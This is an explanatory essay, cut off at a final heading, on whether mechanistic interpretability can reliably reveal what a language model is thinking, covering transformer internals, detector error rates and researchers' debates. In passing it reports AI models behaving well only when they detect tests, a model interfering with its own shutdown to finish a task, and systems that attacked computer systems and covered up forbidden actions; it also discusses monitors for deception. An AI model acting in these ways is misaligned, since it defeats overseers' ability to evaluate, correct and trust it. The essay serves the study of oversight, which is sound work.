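# Can reading a language model's internal computation tell us with confidence what it is thinking?

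## How a language model computes, and what can be observed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody writes the procedure the trained model follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, observes that people design how models learn but not what they learn. It uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to close this gap by studying the computation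 inside the network. It appeals partly because a developer who understood the computation might be able to say what a model is thinking, whatever the model writes.

### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. As an example, we follow "an", the last token of the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", through Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta whose weights anyone can download.

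The model first looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. The row for "an" is that token's embedding. Each row has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The list at one layer, for one token, is an activation.

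This model then applies 32 layers; the older GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It has several "heads" working in parallel. Each head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the current stream. "Diagnostic" and "services" can affect what happens at "an" only through attention. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately. It combines the numbers in the stream into a much larger set of values and passes each one through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The resulting values are the neurons. Each neuron then adds its own fixed list of numbers to the stream, scaled by how active it is.

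Because every part adds its output, the last activation is a plain sum:

final activation = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because the components' outputs are added together, a researcher can work out how much each one contributed directly to the score of any candidate word. (This description leaves out some rescaling steps that complicate the arithmetic a little.) The components are still not independent, because what layer 20 adds to the residual stream, for example, depends on what the first 19 layers have already added.

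The last step is the unembedding, a second table that turns the final activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The system then either picks a token at random according to these probabilities or always picks the most likely one. After "Diagnostic services play an", the most likely token is "essential", with a probability of 0.75.

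A forward pass is one run of the model from input to prediction. The activations at the start and end of the pass are fairly easy to interpret. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, the stream at the first layer encodes little more than which token is present, and applying the unembedding to the stream at the last layer gives the prediction. The model works out that prediction in the layers between.

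### Silent computation and written reasoning

A forward pass produces only a prediction for a single token, but a model can do a fair amount of computation within it. Given "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x", Llama-3.1-8B predicts 47 with near certainty, without writing out any steps.

A language model works through longer problems by writing. The system appends each chosen token to the text and feeds the whole sequence back in, so the next forward pass can use what the last one produced. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out this way before or while it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why hard problems need it. Inside the network, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that first appears at layer 30 can influence layer 31 at the same or later positions, but it can reach layer 5 only through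 a written token, which enters at the bottom of the next pass. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the text at some point, with the text acting as working memory.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that can separate one written token from the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the architecture permits a chain of at most 4,490 operations in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest. These figures don't measure how much silent reasoning a model actually does, and thousands of additions don't necessarily amount to many steps of thought.

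This limit comes from the present design. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state directly from one token to the next, the longest possible chain of silent steps grows with the length of the text. Some researchers have proposed models that feed the final activation back in as the next input, with no token in between. Such a model could reason at length without writing anything a person can read.

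Each written token also gives the model another pass through all its layers, which helps regardless of what the token means. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that models could still solve complex tasks when the tokens they generated were only dots. Experimenters also cannot always separate silent reasoning from written reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in flagship commercial models.

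### What developers can record and change

A developer who has the weights can record every number in this computation. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per activation produces a billion residual-stream values for a text of 1,000 tokens, not counting neuron activations.

The developer can also run the computation again and get the same numbers, although this takes some care. Sending a commercial model the same question twice will probably produce two different answers. Random choice among likely tokens accounts for most of the variation, but some remains even when the system always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the rest to rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. That order depends partly on how many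 other requests the server is handling. The company had a large Qwen model answer "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and further differences followed. With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 runs were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

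Finally, the developer can stop a forward pass at any layer, overwrite any of the numbers, and let the remaining layers continue from the altered values. Since everything else stays the same, any difference in the output comes from the change.

### Why the recordings are not yet an explanation

None of these numbers is labeled. The residual stream also has no "privileged basis", as Elhage and colleagues put it, meaning that nothing in the computation makes its 1,207th number a more natural unit than some blend of 50 others. They point out that someone could rotate the whole stream, mixing every number with every other, and rotate the weights that touch it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before.

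The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result. For this reason, Ferrando and colleagues expect individual neurons to be more likely to mean something on their own. Some do, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

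Training can favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one, as a small calculation in the same paper shows. The example has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model can predict that word with certainty but has to split its probability among three words in the other situations, for an average penalty of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the four, the model splits its probability between two words in every situation, and the average penalty falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

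One function may also be spread across many neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", switching off all six changed the probability of the model's original first choice by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Switching off six random neurons did almost nothing. With the six neurons off, the top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing any single one of the six had little effect because their contributions are redundant, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time could have missed all of them.

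Six of the 86,016 neurons in those layers is still a small group, and some researchers argue that the field gave up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. It is unclear how far this result extends. Shilov and colleagues tested ten million new prompts and could explain the contribution of even one layer with small groups of neurons in only 10.3% of cases.

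### A concept as a direction

The most common alternative is to look for concepts in combinations of numbers. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and a model's activation was (2, 5, 3) when it read a French sentence and (4, −3, 1) when it read an English one. No single number here means "French", and the first is larger for the English sentence.

Suppose the model represents "this text is in French" by the direction (⅓, ⅔, ⅔). We can score how strongly the concept is present with the dot product, which multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results.

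| | Activation | Dot product with (⅓, ⅔, ⅔) |
|---|---|---|
| French sentence | (2, 5, 3) | ⅔ + 10⁄3 + 2 = 6 |
| English sentence | (4, −3, 1) | 4⁄3 − 2 + ⅔ = 0 |

The score distinguishes the two sentences, even though it depends on all three numbers. The same numbers can represent other concepts at the same time. For example, if (⅔, ⅓, −⅔) is the direction for "formal tone", the French sentence scores 1 on it.

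An intervention changes an activation during a run to test whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. For example, six times the French direction is (2, 4, 4). Subtracting this from the French sentence's activation leaves (0, 1, −1), which scores 0 for French and still scores 1 for formal tone. If the later layers use the French direction to choose a language, the model should now lean towards English words, and adding (2, 4, 4) to the English activation should push the model towards French. If neither change has any effect, the direction may track the language of the text without the model using it.

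Experiments on real models apply the same logic to neurons or directions. Shilov and colleagues switched off 42 neurons they had linked to multiplication, across four layers, while the model was factoring 799. Its top answer changed from 47 to 43.

Three numbers allow only three directions at right angles to one another, so a fourth concept's direction has to overlap with others. If the fourth concept has the direction (1, 0, 0), an activation that contains only French, (2, 4, 4), scores 2 for it even though the concept is absent. With thousands of numbers, very many directions can be almost at right angles, so the false scores can stay small. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models use this to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and the single-neuron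 calculation above produces double meanings without it.

The same caution applies to directions generally. Researchers can detect many concepts with a dot product and change the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting the matching direction. But Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, such as representations spread over several interacting groups of directions, and they treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

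A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept, as (⅓, ⅔, ⅔) does for French. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carries out a step of computation. For example, Arora and colleagues studied how a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that handle the middle step, from city to state, and altering those neurons changed the answer.

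A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen property from activations. With enough labelled French and English sentences, a probe on the toy model would learn something close to the French direction, plus a threshold. Other tools don't require choosing a property in advance. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into features from a large learned dictionary, while natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens turn it into words.

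A reading is any statement about what a model represents or is thinking that someone derives from its internals, such as "this activation represents French, at strength 6". To judge whether a reading is right, researchers need ground truth, which is an answer known independently of the reading. They can check a reading about a sentence's language against the sentence itself. But to check a reading such as "the model suspects that this is a test", they have to set up cases in which they already know the answer.

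## The argument that understanding the computation would give confident knowledge

Developers can record and alter every number in a forward pass, and researchers can sometimes say what a direction or a group of neurons stands for. It takes a further argument to get from there to confident knowledge of what a model is thinking. The argument has six premises:

1. There is a fact about what the model is thinking.
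2. The model's own words, including its chain of thought, do not settle that fact.
3. The model's internals encode the fact, and researchers can decode it into human terms.
4. Researchers can check whether a decoding is right.
5. The decoding that passes the check is the only one that fits.
6. The decoding covers enough of the computation to show what the model is not thinking.

Advocates usually treat several of these premises as one. Separating them helps because most critics accept some and deny others, and many uses of interpretability don't require all of them.

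### Which conclusions need which premises

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chat assistant is deceiving a customer about a refund. The most demanding conclusion would be that the assistant is not deceiving the customer and that only its internals could show this, which requires all six premises. Premise 2 is needed because if the chain of thought always revealed deception, the company could read that instead of the internals. Ruling out deception also requires premise 6, since a reading that covers half of the computation could miss deception in the other half.

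The company does not need premise 6 to conclude that the assistant is deceiving the customer, because one clear detection of deception is enough, whatever else is going on in the model. It still needs part of premise 5. A direction that represents deception might be active only because the customer has complained about being lied to, and the company would have to rule out that explanation before it blamed the model. It would not have to choose between two explanations if the assistant is deceiving the customer in both.

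The company needs even less if it only wants an alarm that picks out conversations a person should look at. It can use any signal that accompanies deception often enough. Premises 1, 3 and 4 are enough for this, and premise 3 has to hold for only one property.

The company may need hardly any of the argument to change the model's behaviour. It can subtract a direction and see whether the assistant behaves better, even if the company is wrong about what the direction means.

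### Confidence as an error rate

A claim of "high confidence" is hard to assess without numbers. Suppose a detector reads a model's activations, catches 95% of deceptive episodes and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Suppose also that one episode in 1,000 is deceptive. These are the results for a million episodes:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
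| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, so a flagged episode is deceptive about 8.7% of the time. Honest episodes are so common that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the deceptive ones. A clean result looks much more informative, because it lowers the chance of deception from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000 (50 in 989,060).

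For a flag to be right 95% of the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 20,000. A flag is also more reliable when other evidence already makes deception more likely. If that evidence puts the chance of deception at 1 in 10, a flag from the original detector raises it to about 91%. This may apply to someone investigating a known incident, but not to a monitor that scans all of a model's traffic.

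A clean result is reassuring only if the detector misses the episodes that matter no more often than the rest. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 deceptive episodes are small lies, such as pretending to have checked a file, and 100 are planned deceptions of the kind the company really fears. The detector could catch all 900 small lies but only 50 of the planned deceptions and still score 95%. A clean result would then only halve the chance of a planned deception, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the detector missed 5% of each kind, the chance would fall to about 1 in 200,000.

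The overall score is the same in both cases. The company can only tell them apart using examples of planned deception where it already knows the answer, and those are probably the hardest to collect.

### The case for looking inside

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has committed itself more publicly to interpretability than any other developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. It traces the research programme to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who began the work at Google and continued it at OpenAI. Other researchers had tried to explain why networks did particular things, but Amodei writes that Olah was unusual in pursuing "a comprehensive effort to understand everything they do".

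Researchers try to reverse engineer the network by finding units inside it, working out what each one represents, and tracing how they connect. In early work on image networks, they found a neuron that detected cars using input from wheel detectors that fired just below the car. Language models were harder because most of their neurons mix unrelated concepts. Using sparse autoencoders, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case those 30 million are at most 3% of the total.

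In support of premise 2, Amodei compares asking a model about its intentions to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it, because a deceptive person would lie. He also thinks we can't determine a model's intentions from its design, because no blueprint specifies what the model will do. He quotes Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

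Amodei wants a "brain scan" for models that would very probably expose many kinds of fault, such as dishonesty or a drive for power. He says Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035).

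The 2027 goal does not depend on premise 6 in full, because a company could reliably detect most problems and still have no idea whether the remaining ones are present. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei suggests that people who could see inside models might be able to "systematically block all jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. This is a more ambitious hope, because they would need to know that they had not overlooked any jailbreaks.

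Amodei also addresses the worry that a model could learn to fool the scan. He wants developers to keep interpretability out of training, just as they keep test questions out because a score on questions the model has already practised would mean little. Training might reward a model for appearing well-behaved, and a reading can be an independent check on this only if developers don't train the model to produce good readings. He thinks scanning too often is also a risk, because developers who keep adjusting the training after each scan gradually select for models that pass it.

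Some of the best evidence for optimism comes from a critic, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he compared the field with neuroscience. Neuroscientists can probe a living brain or dissect a dead one, but they record only a small part of what happens, and they can't run the same brain again with only one thing changed. Interpretability researchers can record an entire forward pass, replay it and alter any part of it.

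Nanda gives the example of activation patching. A researcher asks a model what sport Michael Jordan plays, then asks the same about Babe Ruth. During the Babe Ruth run, the researcher replaces the activations in one part of the model with those from the Michael Jordan run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the knowledge about the sport.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, adds that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", and so ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. The point about design is weaker than it looks, given Olah's remark that networks are grown. Researchers' access to the networks is a much stronger reason, and it mostly supports premise 4, because they can test a proposed reading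 by experiment.

Complete access doesn't establish premise 3, because someone could have every number in the computation and still find that no account in human terms fits them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this premise the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks "contain implicit explanations which can be extracted and understood". They argue for it, and much of the disagreement in the field is about whether it is true of large models.

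### Nanda's case for a portfolio

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post from May of that year, responds to the line of thought in Amodei's essay. Nanda used to accept it himself, even in the strong form in which interpretability is the only realistic route to reliable safeguards. (He first read Amodei as making that strong claim, and later added a correction to say that the essay doesn't quite go so far.)

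Nanda agrees that a sufficiently sophisticated deceptive model could say whatever people want to hear, and that faking its internal computation seems harder. But he thinks people who reason this way hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and forget to apply it to interpretability. Current tools miss things, because a concept can be spread across many neurons and sparse autoencoders reproduce activations only approximately. This is a problem for premise 3 and a bigger one for premise 6. Researchers also have no ground truth about what happens inside a model and must rely on substitutes of varying quality, which undermines premise 4. He adds that models seem to have some clean structure and a lot of mess, so explaining the clean part may not explain much of the model.

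In the interview with Wiblin, he illustrates his problem with premise 5. Researchers in David Bau's group altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome. The researchers might have replaced the original fact, as the model's answer suggested, but they might equally have left it in place and added a much "louder" one that drowned it out.

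A later test favoured the second account. When told "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked in which city Barack Obama was born, an altered model answered Rome. The difference matters in practice because a company that thinks it has removed a model's knowledge of bioweapons may only have suppressed it, in which case anyone who gets the weights could probably restore it.

Nanda also told Wiblin about a case in which his team didn't need to examine the model's internal computation. The model had interfered with an attempt to shut it down, which might have indicated a drive for self-preservation. A colleague read its chain of thought and found that it was trying to finish a set of maths problems, which it couldn't do after a shutdown. The team then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and the model stopped interfering.

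This is some evidence against a strong reading of premise 2. The model's words alone were not enough, but combined with a controlled experiment they gave a convincing answer. Still, this model doesn't seem to have been hiding anything, and Amodei's argument is mainly about models that are.

Nanda recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences. Besides reading internals, this could include having a second model check the chain of thought, asking the same question of many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers, and staging opportunities for a model to misbehave. The example with the 95% detector shows why a portfolio might help. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both flag an episode, the chance of deception is about 90%, compared with 8.7% for one flag. If neither flags it, the chance is about 1 in 390,000.

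If the two detectors fail on the same episodes, however, the second one adds nothing. Nanda expects interpretability to be useful largely because its mistakes should differ from those of behavioural tests. A model might pass every behavioural check because it has noticed that it is being tested, but reading its activations might still reveal that it noticed.

He does not expect even the whole portfolio to be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, where "highly reliable" tentatively means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. This is partly because he finds it implausible that anyone could be very confident about a complex property of a complicated system across many unpredictable situations. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did the research, and says he can't reason about that case well.

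*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". His pessimism is therefore mainly about using interpretability to rule misalignment out. The premises have the same asymmetry, since ruling out misalignment requires premise 6 but demonstrating it does not.

### Are there human-sized explanations to find?

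Ten days after Nanda's post, the magazine AI Frontiers published a harsher critique, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), which disputes premise 3. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it just an assumption that AI reasoning consists of "specific, human-graspable processes". They regard a large model as a complex system, like the weather, in which a huge number of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up neurons. People often can't explain their own choices either, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it.

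They support this with an argument about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or about a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, they reason, engineers could presumably have built a vastly smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave something out, and what it leaves out will tend to be the unusual cases where no simple rule works, which are often the cases in which an AI system is dangerous.

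The argument is persuasive against a short explanation of an entire model, but less so against a short statement about one moment. "The assistant is lying about the refund" could be true however complicated the mechanism behind the lie is, just as a thermometer can give the right temperature without tracking any molecules. The unusual cases are a more serious difficulty, mainly for premise 6, because a summary that omits exceptions can't show that none of them is deceptive.

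Hendrycks and Hiscott accept reading a model's internals, but they favour doing it through representation engineering. In this method, researchers choose a property such as honesty, look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with it, and then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that Amodei's comparison with an MRI scanner supports this approach, because a scanner shows blood flow in regions of the brain and nobody uses one to trace a thought neuron by neuron.

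They also complain that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. In 2020 researchers replaced layers of a network with random numbers and found that the maps hardly changed, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. In another case, researchers thought they knew what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences.

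These are good reasons to distrust a reading that merely looks convincing, but they are weaker evidence that no reading can be trusted, because a fairly simple check exposed the mistake in both cases. The conclusion that interpretability research had produced no returns also came a few months before the result that DeepMind's researchers now cite as a model of useful work.

### DeepMind gives up on full reverse engineering

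That result appears in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post published on 1 December 2025 by Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

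Anthropic's interpretability team measured the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. When the team subtracted that difference from the activations while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This crude method worked at least as well as using features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years working on.

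The researchers understood very little of what was happening in Sonnet 4.5, and they didn't need to understand more. They hadn't fully decoded the computation or proved that their account was the only one, and they didn't claim to have covered the whole computation. But they needed some reason to believe that the subtraction had removed the model's awareness of the test and hadn't made the model misbehave by disturbing it in some other way. The DeepMind post treats establishing this as a core difficulty of such experiments.

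The post explains why the team stopped aiming at near-complete reverse engineering. Its members were disappointed with their own and others' progress. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced activations with significant error, and the error showed no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one component of a model, others may compensate, which makes an important component look unimportant. Most existing techniques also work badly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models that reason at length and use tools.

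The team now judges its work by what it calls proxy tasks, which are practical problems with results anyone can check. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Such a task provides the known answer that premise 4 requires, at least for the planted goal.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda described the older ambition as understanding a model so fully that researchers could "say for sure there's no deception there". He thinks the field became too attached to this goal. That certainty requires all six premises, but a team that stops pursuing it can get useful results from far fewer.

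### Gao's defence of the ambitious programme

The DeepMind post calls full reverse engineering one bet among several. Four days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a personal defence of that bet, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares behavioural tests to the common practice of finding mistakes in software by making the program print messages, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger, which lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its contents, tends to reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to be most valuable for questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming.

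Gao also thinks that understanding will stay useful longer than tricks that happen to work. Future systems may be very different from current ones, and we have a chance of predicting when a safety method will stop working only if we know why it works.

Gao acknowledges that the field has far to go. One demanding check is to write an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and see whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest checks of this sort, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao takes the zero scores as a sign that the field can measure its progress for a long time to come, but they also mean that nobody has yet met premise 4 in a strong form.

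Researchers have made progress on small models. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, and Gao can only guess that the methods will extend to existing models.

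A commenter on Gao's post raises what may be the most basic objection. To answer a question about a large model perfectly, a person would have to show that "there's no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer". The commenter is replying to the suggestion that a person with enough time could answer any particular question about the model, even though no one can hold all its detail in their head.

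If that is right, premise 6 matters for positive findings too. To be certain that a model is deceiving a customer, someone must know that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the meaning of what they found. Despite this objection, they can still have ordinary confidence, which tolerates some errors, but certainty seems unattainable.

Other defenders worry more about what the pragmatic approach will crowd out. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone restricted themselves to plans that would produce useful results within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that once researchers compete on practical scores, the work that survives is whatever beat the simple alternatives, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Both are fair warnings about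 basic research, but neither gives much reason to think that full understanding will arrive soon enough to check the models companies are releasing now.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had shifted substantially over the previous year from its long-term plan to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

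Models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This strengthens premise 2 and makes it more necessary to read models' internal computation, but it doesn't make those readings easier to get right.

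The team also has more incidents to investigate. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators already know that something went wrong, so the base rate of deception is higher in these cases, and a reading that points to deception is much more likely to be correct than the same reading in a random conversation.

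Monitoring everyday use is harder. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Lindsey says Anthropic is building monitors on such tools and running them in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It made that assessment four weeks before 2027, the year by which Anthropic had hoped interpretability would reliably detect most problems.

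## What it means to say that a model is thinking something

Premise 1 is that there is a fact about what a model is thinking. Whether this is true depends on what "the model is thinking X" means, and people use the phrase to make at least four different claims.

Take the assistant that a company suspects of deceiving a customer about a refund. It writes that the refund is on its way, while a researcher finds a pattern in its activations that corresponds to "the refund was never sent". The researcher might conclude that:

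1. someone with the right tool can decode this sentence from the activations;
2. the model uses the sentence, so altering the pattern would change what it writes;
3. the model treats the sentence as true;
4. the sentence is a step in the model's reasoning, from which it works out what to write next.

If only the first conclusion is right, the activations may contain a trace of the sentence simply because the customer typed it. If the model also uses the sentence, it may be keeping track of what the customer suspects so that it can give a relevant reply. The reply is a lie only if the model treats the sentence as true. Even then, the reply may be a stock phrase that the model gives to everyone who asks about a refund. To show that the model set out to mislead this customer, the researcher would need evidence that it reasoned from the fact that the refund is missing to a reply that hides that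 fact.

### Decoding, using, believing and reasoning

A model can carry information that it never uses. Suppose one number in an activation is 1 when the text mentions money and 0 otherwise. If every later calculation multiplies that number by zero, a probe can still read it perfectly, but changing it will never alter the output. Something close to this happens in real networks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features from a sparse autoencoder tracked properties of the input but had little effect on the computation.

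An intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe finds. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to identify what was on each square. When they changed an activation to indicate a white tile instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

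A model playing a role can use a claim without treating it as true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three open-weight models to play flat-earthers, medieval physicians, citizens of Orwell's Oceania and a dozen other characters. A model playing a conspiracy theorist answered that the government had obviously filmed the Moon landing on a Hollywood set, but when told only to be a helpful assistant, the same model answered that the landing was real. It presumably had to work with the claim that the landing was faked to write the first answer, but that is a poor reason to say the model believed the claim.

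A model can also treat something as true without reasoning from it. If someone asks in French for the factors of 799, the model has to register that the text is in French to answer in the right language, but it doesn't use that fact to find 17 and 47. A model can also reason from something it doesn't treat as true. To prove that there is no largest prime number, for example, it may start by supposing that there is one. Every later step then depends on that supposition, though the model never treats it as true.

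### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Much interpretability research finds concepts, such as "French" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Chalmers argues that researchers also need to find propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the bridge is large", and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or merely supposing it. Another attitude is credence, which is how probable someone thinks a proposition is.

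He illustrates the difference with a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition would still not be enough, because expecting a war is very different from wanting one.

Some researchers have begun to decode whole propositions. Suppose a text states that Greg lives in Italy and Carlos lives in France. A list of active concepts would not change if the two men swapped countries. Feng and colleagues therefore trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Chalmers considers this suggestive but far from open-ended, because researchers have to choose the kinds of names and relations beforehand.

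Attitudes are even harder to identify. Researchers can train a probe for belief-like states on sentences they know to be true or false, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals with which to label examples of what it wants. A feature can also be active during a behaviour without representing it. Researchers found a "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people, but Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

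Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", in which one system would take in another's computation and list its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. Ideally it would also record which attitudes led to which others. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes "Paris is in France or the Moon is made of cheese", and infinitely many similar statements. Chalmers would restrict the log to attitudes that are active or important, and he expects the work to take decades.

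None of this requires a model to be conscious. Chalmers suggests using the word "attitude" in a broader sense that doesn't presuppose a mind. In this sense, we can usefully say that a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70, without settling whether it has experiences. Premise 1 is much easier to defend in this broader sense, which is all that a company investigating a refund needs.

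### Conditions for belief

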